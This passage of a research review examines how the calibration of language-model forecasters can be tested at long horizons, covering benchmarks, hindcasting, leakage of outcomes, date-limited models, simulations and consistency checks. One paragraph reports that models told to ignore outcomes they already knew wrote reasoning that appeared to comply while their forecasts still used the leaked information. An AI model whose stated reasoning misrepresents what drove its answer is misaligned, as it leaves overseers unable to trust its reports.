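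The sample is also weak. If the 60 tasks were evenly divided, there were only about 20 at each horizon. The tasks at 60 days were also different from those at 7. More than half of the full benchmark came from question-answering tests whose answers already existed. The date attached to those tasks limits what the model may search for, and there is no later outcome to predict. Chen and colleagues balanced the 60 tasks by type of answer, so some of them may not have been forecasts.

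The base rate was the most important part of LEAP. Without it, the average gap between confidence and accuracy rose from 0.09 to 0.21, worse than the ordinary method's 0.18. Giving the ordinary method the same base rate reduced its gap to 0.15. Some of the ordinary method's overconfidence therefore came from neglecting the base rate, a mistake that should matter more at longer horizons, where the evidence is less informative about the outcome.

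### Why transfer between subjects isn't enough

Turtel and colleagues found that training models to forecast led to gains on Metaculus questions, and Chandak and colleagues found that it led to gains on general-knowledge benchmarks, but neither result was a test of longer horizons.

The answer to a general-knowledge question is already fixed, so the only uncertainty is whether the model knows it. A long-range forecast adds uncertainty about what will change. For example, a model may be 95% sure who leads a political party today. If party leaders have a 40% chance of staying in office for five years, the chance that this person will lead the party in five years is 0.95 × 0.40, or 38%. A general-knowledge test checks only the 95% estimate. A forecast for next week also depends on the chance that the leader stays in office, but that chance is so close to 1 that an error in estimating it hardly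 affects the score.

Skill learned on one kind of question may not transfer to another, even at short horizons. Murphy's comparison includes Foresight-32B, a model that the company Lightning Rod Labs trained with Turtel and colleagues' method. On 293 dataset outcomes from the November round, at the same three horizons, it scored 0.180, worse than the base rates' 0.161. The difference isn't statistically significant, and the base rates had the advantage of being specific to ForecastBench's own types of question. Still, training on news questions had not given the model any visible skill on the dataset questions.

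A proper test of transfer between horizons would keep the kind of question the same and change only the deadline. Developers could train one model on outcomes that arrive within 30 days and another on outcomes up to a year ahead, then compare their calibration at 90, 180 and 365 days. ForecastBench now has outcomes at all these horizons, but no one seems to have published such a comparison.

### Do stronger models forecast growth worse?

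In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) examined whether more capable language models also make better long-range forecasts. They tested 29 models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude Opus 4.6, and calculated the rank correlation between the models' capability, measured by an index of their results on standard AI benchmarks, and their forecasting accuracy. This correlation is 1 if stronger models always forecast better and −1 if they always forecast worse.

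In the first test, ForecastBench-Sim, computer players compete in Freeciv, a strategy game about building empires. A program stops each game partway through and writes a report on the state of the world. A language model reads the report and forecasts quantities such as a nation's treasury, territory and population at seven later points. Every game is new, so no model can have seen the outcome.

For each quantity, the models forecast the 10th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 90th percentiles. The researchers scored these forecasts with the CRPS, which combines the Brier scores for every possible threshold. More capable models tended to be more accurate at the nearest horizon, where the correlation between capability and accuracy was 0.67. They tended to be less accurate at the furthest horizon, where the correlation was −0.42, although the 95% confidence interval (−0.72 to −0.02) only just excludes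 zero.

The reversal appeared in all four quantities that often shrink during a game, but not in the other two, one of which, the number of technologies a nation has discovered, can never fall. Of the six, only the treasury had a correlation that was significant on its own. It lost more than 40% of its peak value in 91% of games.

To find the cause, Merrill and colleagues simulated 50 epidemics in which cases grow exponentially until a public-health measure brings them down. The models received the first 60 steps, all from the rising phase, as a list of unlabelled numbers and forecast up to 210 steps ahead. The correlation was −0.62. In a control experiment, the series grew in a straight line and then dropped in the same way. The correlation there was +0.61, so a sudden drop alone doesn't put stronger models at a disadvantage.

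When fast growth is followed by a drop, the errors from extending an exponential curve have no practical limit. If cases double every 20 steps, continuing the trend for 210 steps multiplies them by about 1,400. A straight line that rose from zero over the first 60 steps would reach only 4.5 times its value at step 60 over the same period. The stronger models detected the exponential growth more clearly and extended it further.

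The same pattern appeared in real data, which the models again saw as bare numbers:

| Data | Series | Horizon | Correlation between capability and accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily COVID-19 cases | 60 countries | 30 to 210 days | −0.54 |
| House prices, from December 2005 | 19 US cities | 36 months | −0.67 |
| Prices during hyperinflation | 12 episodes | 12 to 48 months | −0.59 |
| Measles cases, 1928–1962 | 1,339 seasons in US states and territories | 2 weeks | +0.64 |
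| Measles cases, 1928–1962 | The same seasons | 20 weeks | −0.41 |

Two sets of influenza data showed no reversal. Before testing either disease, Merrill and colleagues had specified that fast growth followed by a possible break would trigger the reversal, and they attribute the influenza result to epidemics that rose less steeply. This makes it less likely that the reversal comes from disease data in general.

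### What a yes-or-no question misses

The stronger models' long-range errors were concentrated in the highest of their five values. In the simulated games, the correlation between capability and the accuracy of the 90% value fell from 0.78 at the nearest horizon to −0.57 at the furthest, while the correlation for the 10% value hardly changed. The stronger models had raised their estimate of how far growth could go without lowering their estimate of how bad a crash could be.

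Two very different forecasts can get the same score on a yes-or-no question. For example, two forecasters might both give an 80% chance that a town will have 500 measles cases in 20 weeks and a 20% chance that the epidemic will keep growing, in which case the cautious forecaster expects 2,000 cases and the bold one 200,000. If the town has 500 cases, both get a Brier score of 0.04 on whether there would be more than 1,000, because both said 20%. The CRPS adds up the Brier scores across all thresholds. Both forecasters score 0.04 at every threshold from 500 up to their higher number, so the CRPS is 0.04 × 1,500 = 60 for the cautious forecaster and 0.04 × 199,500 = 7,980 for the bold one.

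In the simulated games, stronger models did better on yes-or-no questions, with a correlation of +0.45. When the researchers rescored the same five-value forecasts as probabilities for a single threshold, the correlation was +0.50 on the quantities that often shrink. ForecastBench would not reveal this fault, and most outcome-based training would not correct it, because both use yes-or-no questions. A hospital planning its beds needs to know whether to expect 2,000 cases or 200,000.

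But a high upper value can be reasonable. In the example, the bold forecast would have the better expected score if the chance of 200,000 cases were above 10%. Any test that includes only episodes in which growth stopped will penalise such a forecast, even if it was reasonable at the time. Merrill and colleagues chose the COVID-19, housing and hyperinflation series because the trend had broken, and the trend also broke in every epidemic they simulated. They acknowledge that the three real datasets can't show how often models would fail in ordinary use.

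The measles data are more convincing on this point because they include every usable season from 35 years, mild or severe. Stronger models' high values were closer to the outcome in severe seasons but hurt their scores more in routine seasons, which were more common. The simulated games were not selected by outcome either. In both datasets, the reversal at long range was weaker than in the data selected by outcome.

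The CRPS also mixes calibration with sharpness, which is how narrow the forecast range is. Adler, Chang and colleagues (2025) point this out in *Beyond Accuracy*, a study of models that forecast series of numbers. A direct test of calibration would count how often the outcome was below the 90% value at each horizon. The correlations show that stronger models made worse forecasts overall and that the problem is in the upper values, but they don't give that frequency.

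### Knowing the subject does not always help

A forecaster who knows that the numbers describe an epidemic should expect them to fall eventually. When Merrill and colleagues named the country and starting date of the COVID-19 series, the correlation rose from −0.49 to +0.39. The models may have remembered what happened, so this isn't a clean test of judgement. A vaguer hint, that the numbers described a communicable disease, reduced the reversal in the 20-week measles forecasts from −0.50 to −0.08. Telling the models only that the trend might not continue made no difference for COVID-19 or hyperinflation.

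Even naming the subject had no effect on the hyperinflation forecasts. The models knew the history, since they correctly identified the crisis in 46 of 48 direct questions. While forecasting Brazilian prices in the late 1980s, Claude Opus 4.6 noted that a currency reform could stabilise them, but it still followed the trend and gave a middle estimate about seven million times too high. This weakens the argument that a language model will forecast well at long range because it has read so much history, since it also has to use that history when it chooses a number.

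To find the source of the problem, the researchers compared two sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1, each before and after post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. On the simulated epidemics, both larger size and post-training made the long-range errors worse. Post-training made the error at least ten times larger on 41% of the series for the smaller model and 63% for the larger one. It never caused an increase that large in a control with straight-line growth and no crash. But Llama's post-training was not designed to teach forecasting, so this experiment doesn't show how outcome-based training would affect long-range errors.

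More reasoning did not make the models more careful about the trend. Most of these tests kept reasoning to a minimum, but in the simulated games the reversal was slightly stronger among models that reasoned normally, with a correlation of −0.56.

### Models that build on their own forecasts

Many models that forecast series of numbers can predict only a fixed number of steps at once. To go further, they add their own forecast to the data and predict again. Adler and colleagues tested five general-purpose models of this type and two conventional ones on six datasets, from heart rates measured every second to monthly counts of patents.

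They measured calibration by comparing each forecast percentile with the share of outcomes that fell below it. If 83% of outcomes fell below the 90th percentile, the error there would be 7 points. The general-purpose models' average error was close to 5 points or lower on every dataset except patents, and lower overall than the conventional models' error. Accuracy and calibration got only slightly worse at longer horizons. On online reviews, shopping and crime, the calibration error was still around 5 points or less at 64 steps ahead, which is less than three days for the hourly reviews data and about two months for the daily shopping and crime data.

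How a model restarts makes a large difference. The simplest method adds only the middle of the forecast to the data, as if it had been observed. Adler and colleagues say this is known to harm probability forecasts significantly. For example, if a series moves randomly each hour with a standard deviation of 1, a model that correctly forecasts 16 hours at a time gives a standard deviation of √16, or 4, for hour 16. It then treats its middle forecast for that hour as observed, so it gives a standard deviation of 1 for hour 17, when the correct figure is √17, or 4.1. Its 80% range for hour 17 will contain the outcome only 24% of the time. At hour 64, the model again gives 4 when the correct figure is 8, and its 80% range will contain the outcome 48% of the time.

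Every 16-hour forecast in this example is perfectly calibrated if it starts from real data, so the overconfidence comes entirely from the way the model joins the forecasts. One remedy is to draw a random value from the forecast at each step, continue from there, and repeat the whole process many times. This carries the uncertainty forward but takes much more computing. A language model would make the same mistake if it reasoned about 2031 by assuming the most likely events of 2027 and then whatever would most likely follow from them.

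Learned weather models also use each forecast as input for the next, but they run as ensembles, so uncertainty can grow from step to step. Small faults in the model can still accumulate, as they did in ECMWF's learned ensemble, which developed biases, and in GenCast's seasonal forecasts, which were overconfident.

The redesigned model from Schloer and colleagues did better, but they could subtract its average error only because they had many past outcomes at the same lead times. Developers of language models have no comparable set of outcomes for five-year questions.

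### How far ahead has anyone measured?

The longest horizon at which a study has separately compared a language model's calibration on real outcomes appears to be 60 days. That study, by Chen and colleagues, had a small sample, and the figure it published is a difference between two methods. Murphy's scores cover dataset questions up to 90 days ahead and market questions up to five months ahead, but pool the horizons. Merrill and colleagues scored forecasts of real prices up to four years ahead, but the episodes were long over and the measure doesn't isolate calibration.

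Researchers could already use ForecastBench's one-year outcomes to measure calibration directly at that horizon, though the first results would be for models from 2024. ForecastBench has no outcomes yet for its longer horizons.

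## Can past data or simulated worlds replace the wait for outcomes?

Climate scientists test ten-year forecasts without waiting ten years by running today's models from past dates and comparing the results with what happened. AI researchers test language models in much the same way, but so far only over weeks or months, because a model's training data may include the outcome.

### How climate centres hindcast

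Decadal prediction is the attempt to forecast regional climate from one year to a few decades ahead. *Decadal climate prediction* (Meehl, Goddard and colleagues, 2014) describes how modelling centres test it. They fix one version of a climate model, set its ocean and atmosphere to the conditions observed on a past date, and run it without any later observations of the weather or the ocean. They repeat this for many start dates, usually every year or every five years from 1960, with several runs per date.

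Each run drifts from the observed starting state towards the model's own typical climate. The modellers correct for this drift by subtracting the average error at each lead time, as in shorter-range forecasting.

But if the 1981 hindcast helped to set that average, the correction already contains part of the answer for 1981. Cross-validation avoids this by calculating the correction for each hindcast from only the other hindcasts. Leaving out the hindcast under test matters most in small samples. If the errors are independent apart from the shared bias, including it makes the average squared error 19% too small with ten start dates and 56% too small with three.

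In CMIP5, the predecessor of CMIP6, the centres had only three start dates for 30-year hindcasts. With so few outcomes to estimate a correction for the later years, Meehl and Teng reused the correction for year 10 in years 11–30, assuming that most of the drift was over by year 10.

An average correction also fails if the model warms too quickly. Meehl and colleagues show that the corrected hindcasts are then too cold early in the record and too warm late in it. The error is largest at the two ends of the record, and a forecast of the future starts after the record ends.

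A good hindcast score for the first few years may also be weak evidence of skill in the tenth. For heat in the upper North Atlantic, the starting state contributes most of the predictable information in the early years. After about eight years, greenhouse gases and other outside influences contribute more.

Researchers can also test long-range forecasting by comparing old forecasts with what happened. In *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (2020), Hausfather and colleagues did this for 17 projections of global temperature published between 1970 and 2007. Ten were consistent with the warming that followed, and 14 were once the researchers adjusted for differences between assumed and actual emissions. The adjusted figure tests the models' physics, but someone planning for 2050 also needs a good forecast of emissions. The modellers could not have known the outcomes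 in advance. However, all 17 projections concern the same slow rise in global temperature over overlapping decades, so they are far from 17 independent tests.

### Why a language model can't go back ten years

A hindcast of a ten-year question needs a forecast date at least ten years ago. *The best forecasters agree with themselves*, from FutureSearch, which builds AI forecasting agents, points out that every current model has those ten years in its weights, so its answers would come from stored information about the decade instead of forecasting. Climate modellers also know how the past turned out and may have tuned their models to fit it, but a language model can store specific facts, such as the date a government fell, that a climate model's few tuned settings can't.

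Telling a model to ignore outcomes it has already learned does not work. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) compared models given this instruction with models that had not learned the outcomes, and found a 52% gap in Brier scores. The models' written reasoning appeared to follow the instruction even when the forecasts reflected leaked information, so reading it was not a reliable way to detect the leak.

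Forecast accuracy alone cannot always reveal whether a model is recalling outcomes instead of predicting them. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026) found that larger open models had memorized economic outcomes and could recall them when given only a date. It is harder to establish whether a model uses these memories in its forecasts, because economic records contain too few observations for a statistically powerful test.

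The safer method is to ask only about events after the model's training data ends. This limits the horizon to the time since then, and the same limit applies to outcome-based training. Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model, has training data up to January 2026, so in December 2026 its longest possible hindcast is about 11 months. GPT-3.5 Turbo's knowledge ends in 2021, so researchers could already test it on five-year forecasts, but it is much weaker than the models people now want to use.

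The questions also expire, because one that is safe for this year's models may be in the training data of next year's, as *Hindcast* (2026) notes. The project therefore replays prediction markets alongside fixed monthly copies of Reddit, and can add newly resolved markets whenever a new model appears. This keeps the test usable but doesn't lengthen the forecast horizon for the newest models.

### A frozen copy of the web

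FutureSearch calls its version of hindcasting "pastcasting". *Bench to the Future* (Wildman, Bosse and colleagues, 2025) introduced FutureSearch's first benchmark, which had hundreds of questions. The third edition, BTF-3, had about 1,900 questions in summer 2026 and now has 2,386. Of these, 2,015 are yes-or-no questions and the rest have numeric answers.

Each question comes with tens of thousands of web pages that FutureSearch saved before the question resolved. An AI agent searches these pages instead of the live web, and the server does not return anything dated after the forecast date. FutureSearch's *Iterating on a forecaster without waiting for the future* (2026) reports a cost of about $1 per forecast and scores for the whole set within hours.

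All systems answer the same questions from the same pages, so the benchmark can detect small differences between them. On 1,810 questions, FutureSearch's own system beat Claude Opus 4.8 by 0.010 ± 0.003 on a scale similar to the Brier score's.

In one comparison, FutureSearch ran Claude Opus 4.8 in two harnesses, the software through which a model searches and uses tools. The two tied on questions 30 days ahead, but FutureSearch's harness did better at 60 days, with a Brier score of 0.145 against 0.154 for Anthropic's (p = 0.03). The benchmark includes so many comparisons that one such result could be luck, but it suggests that a choice with no visible effect at one month can matter at two.

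The forecast dates are in late April and May 2026, and Claude Opus 5, the best single model on the benchmark, has training data up to May. FutureSearch therefore tested whether it had already learned the outcomes. It failed all five questions about events that May, including who won the Kentucky Derby and Eurovision. Its lead over other models was no larger on the questions closest to its training data, and it made fewer near-certain forecasts than most of them. Memorised outcomes are therefore unlikely to explain its lead. But it may still have an advantage over models with older training data, which covers less of the news from spring 2026.

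FutureSearch's own system leads the benchmark, so outside results are a useful check. Its bot came second of 284 in Metaculus's summer 2026 bot tournament, and its best entry on ForecastBench was 19th of 506. The company also reports that pastcasting ranked forecasters in much the same order as live questions did. That is decent evidence that pastcasting can replace a wait of weeks or months, the time BTF-3's questions take to resolve. FutureSearch plans longer horizons for later editions.

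### How answers leak

The choice of questions can reveal the answers, even if researchers hide later articles and choose a model with an early enough cutoff. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a 2021 question on whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. A forecaster who knows that someone is scoring the question in 2025 can deduce that the answer is no, because the Queen would not have turned 100 until 2026.

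Questions with distant deadlines are especially likely to reveal their answers in tests on past data. One well-known dataset of questions that resolved between June 2023 and January 2024 included one on whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036. That question could have resolved by January 2024 only if the war had already happened, so its inclusion revealed the answer. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in that dataset, and at least 10% in another, revealed their answers in this way. They recommend using only questions for which every possible answer could have been confirmed by the time of the test. For ten-year questions, that generally means waiting the full ten years.

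Writing the questions afterwards causes a different bias, because newspapers mostly report things that happened. Paleka and colleagues found that even weak classifiers could correctly answer over 80% of the yes-or-no questions in one news-based set. Some questions were oddly specific, such as whether a body would turn up in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit. Conversely, if a company closes early in 2025, few later articles mention it, so nobody generates a question about its revenue that autumn, even though a forecaster in 2024 could reasonably have faced one. Over ten years, many more companies, parties and products disappear, so a set of questions written from today's news would make the world look too stable.

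Search engines can also leak information about the future through their rankings. Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" with results restricted to dates before 2020. One result had the wrong date, and another was an article about the Electoral College that is unlikely to have ranked highly for that search before the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021.

A frozen copy of the web helps more with wrong dates than with search rankings. FutureSearch's search tool starts with a live search, then keeps only the pages it has saved copies of, so the present-day ranking still influences what the agent reads. This probably matters little for a forecast date a few months ago, but it could matter a great deal for one ten years ago.

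Stated training cutoffs are also unreliable. A version of GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, gave its cutoff as October 2023 and answered that it had no information about later events. When Paleka and colleagues told it that its cutoff was November, it gave the correct date of a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that month. This may have been a guess, since newspapers had discussed the visit in October. FutureSearch measured the cutoffs of three models by asking them about dated events and found that the stated cutoffs of two were months off.

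### Models that have read only old text

A more radical solution is to train a new model only on text from before a chosen year. *DatedGPT* (2026) presents twelve such models with yearly cutoffs from 2013 to 2024, each with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Other models have much earlier cutoffs. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a model with 13 billion parameters trained on English text from before 1931, and *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) presents TypewriterLM, which has 7.24 billion parameters.

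In principle, these models can make ten-year or even fifty-year forecasts whose outcomes we already know. Levine and colleagues made a first attempt by measuring how improbable short descriptions of nearly 5,000 historical events were according to talkie. The improbability rose for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off.

This curve doesn't yet measure forecasting skill, because unfamiliar language can also raise a model's surprise. When Luo and colleagues rewrote a modern common-sense test in nineteenth-century prose, TypewriterLM's score rose from 36% to 40%, while a modern model's fell from 66% to 54%. Surprise at a sentence also isn't a probability for a precisely defined event, so it doesn't measure calibration.

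Even these models leak some information from after their training cutoffs. Talkie can produce some details of the Second World War and the founding of the United Nations. Luo and colleagues traced two of TypewriterLM's leaks, about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, to publications that began before 1913. The library records gave the year a series began, so later volumes passed the filter. TypewriterLM's leaks were rare, though, and covered at most 0.6% of the later events tested.

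A bigger problem is that the models are weak. On an easy science test for schoolchildren, TypewriterLM answered 43% of questions correctly and talkie 56%, compared with 77% for a modern model of 4 billion parameters. When asked about events from before its cutoff, TypewriterLM gave the right year and a correct explanation only 6% of the time, so it has little to base a forecast on. Models with recent cutoffs have more text to learn from, and *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (2026) brought some of them within a few percentage points of ordinary small models, but small models are still far weaker than the best current ones.

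He, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models*, say that their date-limited models give a conservative lower bound on forecast accuracy. This is reasonable if more capable models forecast at least as well, but Merrill and colleagues found that they often did worse on long-range forecasts of growth. We therefore could not reliably infer a frontier model's calibration at ten years from a small model's.

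Date-limited models are better suited to studying transfer itself. Researchers could train a model on text up to 1920, give it outcome-based training on one-month questions from the next few years, and then score its ten-year forecasts. A second model trained with ten-year questions would provide a comparison. Nobody seems to have published such an experiment. It could show that calibration transfers in at least one language model, although a failure might only mean that the model was too weak.

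They can also show how much leakage matters. In a financial test, *DatedGPT* found that access to later text made models look significantly more profitable. But *Does Training on Future Data Pay?* (2026), a study of models that forecast series of numbers, found no consistent benefit from later data. In 12 of 20 combinations of model and horizon in US data, the versions without later data had smaller errors in every comparison. An evaluator therefore can't correct for leakage by subtracting a standard amount from the score.

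### Simulated worlds

A simulated world produces outcomes at any horizon as fast as the computer can run it. Those outcomes can't be in any model's training data, and researchers can rerun the world from the same point as often as they like. If an event happens in 600 of 1,000 reruns, its true chance is about 60%, with a standard error of 1.5 percentage points, so a forecast of 70% is clearly wrong. A real-world question resolves only once, and that one outcome can't show whether the true chance was 60% or 70%.

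Known probabilities also make it possible to study how forecasters learn. In *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, Levy (2025) treated the answers to simple arithmetic problems, all between 25 and 75, as percentage chances and randomly drew a yes or no from each. Levy rewarded one model based on the true percentage, another based on the random outcome, and a third only for using the right answer format. In one run, the model trained on outcomes did almost as well as the one trained on true percentages, but in another run its performance was closer to that of the model trained only on format. The same training method can therefore give quite different results depending on the random draws.

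A simulation is limited to the processes its designers put in. Suppose they build a bond market in which every company rated CCC/C has the same constant annual chance of default, set to the real first-year rate. A forecaster trained there would learn to compound that rate. Its forecasts would be perfectly calibrated in the simulation but would greatly overstate the five-year default risk of real CCC/C companies.

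Designers can reduce this problem by building many worlds with different rules. Hazard rates could fall over time in some worlds and rise or change suddenly in others. If a forecaster trained on short horizons stays calibrated at long ones, even in worlds with rules that weren't in its training, it has probably learned something general about how uncertainty grows. But the designers still choose the range of rules, and they can't include a kind of invention or institution that nobody has thought of. Testing one climate model against another model's output, treated as the truth, has the same limitation.

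Bad results in simulations are more informative than good ones. If a forecaster becomes overconfident at long range in a simple world with fixed rules, there is little reason to expect it to do better in a world whose rules change. The simulated epidemics, for example, exposed a long-range fault that also appeared in real data. Success in a simulation is weaker evidence, because the designers may have left out difficulties that exist in the real world.

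### How many independent tests are there?

Even without leakage, hindcasts provide few independent tests of long-range forecasts, because thirty years of outcomes contain only three non-overlapping ten-year windows. A researcher could start a hindcast every month and get 241, but neighbouring ones would share 119 of their 120 months. Meehl and colleagues note that decadal prediction has far fewer independent starting states than weather forecasting, and that in 2014 nobody had settled how many it needed.

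Asking more questions about the same period helps less than one might expect, because forecasts for the same period tend to share their errors. Suppose there are n questions, and that the forecast errors on any two of them have a correlation of r. If each error has variance σ², the variance of the average error is

σ² × [1 + (n − 1)r] ÷ n.

With independent questions it would be σ² ÷ n. The number of independent questions that would give the same precision is therefore

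effective sample size = n ÷ [1 + (n − 1)r].

| Correlation between errors | 50 questions | 200 questions | 2,000 questions | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 200 | 2,000 | none |
| 0.01 | 34 | 67 | 95 | 100 |
| 0.05 | 14 | 18 | 20 | 20 |
| 0.1 | 8 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

If questions have a correlation r of 0.1, 200 of them carry about as much information as 10 independent ones, and 2,000 carry hardly any more. Adding questions can never provide more information than 1 ÷ r independent ones would.

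Suppose a forecaster says 70% on 200 ten-year questions and half of the events happen. If the outcomes were independent, the standard error would be 3.2 percentage points, and the 20-point gap would be overwhelming evidence of overconfidence. If each pair of outcomes had a correlation of 0.1, the standard error would be 15 points, and a perfectly calibrated forecaster could easily get this result.

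Spreading the questions over separate periods helps much more. If 200 questions come from ten periods, with 20 in each, and errors have a correlation of 0.1 within a period and none between periods, the effective sample size is 69. BTF-3's forecast dates all fall within a few weeks of one another. FutureSearch calculates its uncertainty ranges by resampling questions as if they were independent, so the ranges may be too narrow for judging how the same systems would do in another year.

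Comparing two forecasters on the same questions is easier than measuring the calibration of either, because a surprise that hurts both partly cancels out. But it doesn't cancel if they have bet on different outcomes. Suppose 100 questions all depend on an election with even odds. An honest forecaster says 50% on each and gets a Brier score of 0.25 (lower is better). Another assumes that one party will win and says 90% or 10% accordingly. That forecaster is equally likely to score 0.01 or 0.81, averaging 0.41. If several forecasters gamble this way, one of them will probably top the ranking.

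To expose such luck, Paleka and colleagues recommend testing forecasters over several separate periods, each with its own forecast date. Twelve such periods take one year with one-month questions and 120 years with ten-year questions.

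## Can long-range forecasts be judged before any outcome is known?

Some mistakes in long-range forecasts can be detected before the outcome is known, such as giving an event a 30% chance of happening by 2030 but a 20% chance by 2035. Researchers have proposed several ways of using such clues to judge long-range forecasts early. All of these methods measure something other than accuracy, so their value depends on how closely what they measure correlates with accuracy at long horizons.

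### Logical consistency

In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) asked two OpenAI models about 50 quantities that can move in only one direction, such as the number of people who have climbed Mount Everest. The models predicted each quantity in five different years between 2025 and 2040. GPT-4's predictions were badly out of order for 16% of the quantities, and the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo's for 42%.

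Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, tested ten rules of probability. For example, the chances of an event and its opposite must add up to 100%, and an event can't be more likely than something it implies. The chance that A and B both happen must equal the chance of A multiplied by the chance of B if A happens. The same rules govern risk that accumulates over time:

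P(by 2035) = P(by 2030) + [1 − P(by 2030)] × P(2031–2035, if not by 2030).

Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 20% chance by 2030, a 25% chance in the following five years if it has not happened by then, and a 30% chance by 2035. The probability rises with the later deadline, as it should, but the first two forecasts imply a 40% chance by 2035 (0.20 + 0.80 × 0.25). A forecaster who expects the risk to fall over time can still pass this check, because it uses the forecaster's own estimate for the later period instead of assuming a constant hazard rate.

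To measure how serious a contradiction is, Paleka and colleagues treat the forecasts as market prices and calculate the profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against them. The prices adjust with each trade, so the profit is limited. If p is the forecast for an event and q the forecast for its opposite, the guaranteed profit is

−2 ln[√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q)].

Forecasts of 50% and 60%, which should add up to 100%, give a profit of 0.01, the threshold for failing a check. The total for forecasts of 89% and 1% is also ten points off, but they give a profit of 0.057 because an error matters more near 0% or 100%.

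The researchers ran the checks on eight language models from 2024 and compared the results with Brier scores on questions that resolved that summer. More consistent forecasters were usually more accurate. One overall measure of inconsistency had a correlation with the Brier score of 0.85 for questions from forecasting websites and 0.66 for questions written from news articles. The rule for A and B together had the highest correlation, up to 0.92. The rule about opposites had a correlation of 0.60 on one set of questions and −0.36 on the other.

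This relationship arises partly because stronger models do better at both tasks. But the models' error rates on a general-knowledge exam correlated only 0.55 and 0.38 with the same Brier scores, so consistency probably gives some extra information about forecasting. The number of models was small, and all the questions resolved within months.

Paleka and colleagues also wrote 900 questions about events up to 2028 and used them to build 3,000 consistency checks. GPT-4o failed 7% of the checks where one event implies another, but 66% of those on the probability that two events both happen.

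Chandak and colleagues used these questions to test the model they had trained on OpenForesight, in one of the few tests of how short-range training affects forecasts years ahead. In their detailed results, contradictions fell by 15% on the profit measure and 4% on the other measure. (The main text gives 44% and 19%, which doesn't match.) The model got worse at the simplest rule, as contradictions between an event and its opposite rose by 46% on the profit measure. Training on quickly resolving questions therefore made long-range forecasts slightly more coherent overall, but it is not yet known whether it made them more accurate.

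Making forecasts consistent doesn't reliably improve them. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted a small model's forecasts to satisfy one consistency rule, the forecasts came closer to satisfying it, but they were not reliably more accurate or more consistent with other rules.

Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, found the same problem with a newer model. They had GPT-5.1 forecast 1,587 ForecastBench questions and related questions that another model had written. They then asked it to reconcile its forecasts within each group of related questions. It removed every contradiction, but its Brier score got 4% worse.

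A small model that Yuan and colleagues trained for the task did better. It read the reasoning behind each forecast in a group, improved the Brier score by 9.3% and reduced contradictions by 82–90%. When they dropped consistency from its training goals, the Brier score still improved by 9.7%, but when they hid the reasoning, the improvement fell to 2.7%. Most of the gain in accuracy therefore came from rereading the evidence rather than from making the forecasts consistent with each other.

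One mathematical guarantee is that the smallest adjustment that makes a set of forecasts consistent can't increase the set's total squared distance from the true probabilities, because true probabilities never contradict each other. Yuan and colleagues imagine a forecaster who gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least 1% of the vote but a 50% chance of winning by at least 5%. The smallest adjustment changes both forecasts to 45%. If the true chances are 40% and 30%, the total squared error falls from 0.04 to 0.025. But the first forecast was correct before the adjustment and is now wrong, so anyone who needed only that forecast is worse off.

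A forecaster can also pass every check and still be badly miscalibrated. The earlier forecaster who assumed a hazard rate of 2% a month instead of 1% gives an event a 70% chance of happening within five years when the true chance is 45%. If that forecaster compounds the monthly rate correctly, the forecasts for every deadline are consistent with each other.

### Forecasts that describe a plausible world

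The best AI forecasters rarely break the simplest rules of probability, so FutureSearch has developed a broader test. Suppose an agent gives an 8% chance that Russia will invade a European country other than Ukraine, and a 7% chance that it will invade Austria. These forecasts break no rule of probability, but together they imply an 88% chance that Austria would be among the targets if Russia invaded any such country. Common sense is enough to see that this is far too high, so at least one of the two forecasts is wrong.

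In FutureSearch's test, a reviewing model goes through an agent's forecasts in date order, looks for combinations like this and revises the numbers until they are consistent with each other. The score is the average change per forecast in percentage points, so lower is better.

The company applied this to nine agents that had answered the same 1,430 yes-or-no questions from BTF-3. The agent built on Claude Opus 5 needed the least revision, 0.96 points per question, and was also the most accurate. The one built on Claude Sonnet 5 needed the most, 2.04 points, and was the least accurate. Across all nine, the rank correlation between consistency and accuracy was 0.85. Without using any outcomes, consistency also separated 26 of the 36 pairs of agents, compared with 22 for the Brier score.

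The revisions improved the Brier scores of all nine agents, though only four of the gains were statistically significant and the largest was 0.003. Agents that needed more revision generally gained more, which suggests that the review was finding real errors and not just differences in style.

Nine agents are a small sample, and some were the same model running in different software. Even if all nine were independent, a correlation of 0.85 would have a 95% confidence interval from about 0.4 to 0.97. FutureSearch also has a commercial interest in the result, since it sells forecasting.

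All the questions resolved within weeks or months, so using the measure for decades assumes that a relationship found at short range carries over to long range, which is what is in doubt. FutureSearch argues that nothing in the procedure favors 30-day questions over 30-year ones. That is true of the procedure, but the correlation with accuracy could still be weaker at 30 years. The company says it wouldn't put decade-long trust in any single number, but considers consistency the best signal available.

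Its main argument is that forecasts are unlikely to be consistent but wrong, because many reasonable-looking forecasts would have to err in a coordinated way. This is plausible over a few weeks, since errors in forecasting an election, a share price and a court case have little in common. Over ten years, a single assumption about economic growth or the pace of technology can push hundreds of forecasts in the same direction. The stronger models that extended exponential growth too far in Merrill and colleagues' tests would probably have produced forecasts that were consistent but wrong.

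The result also depends on the reviewing model's judgement. An agent whose assumptions match the reviewer's will need few revisions, even if those assumptions are wrong. In eight cases, the reviewer also recorded a different number from the one it had reached in its reasoning, and FutureSearch corrected these errors.

### How forecasts should change over time

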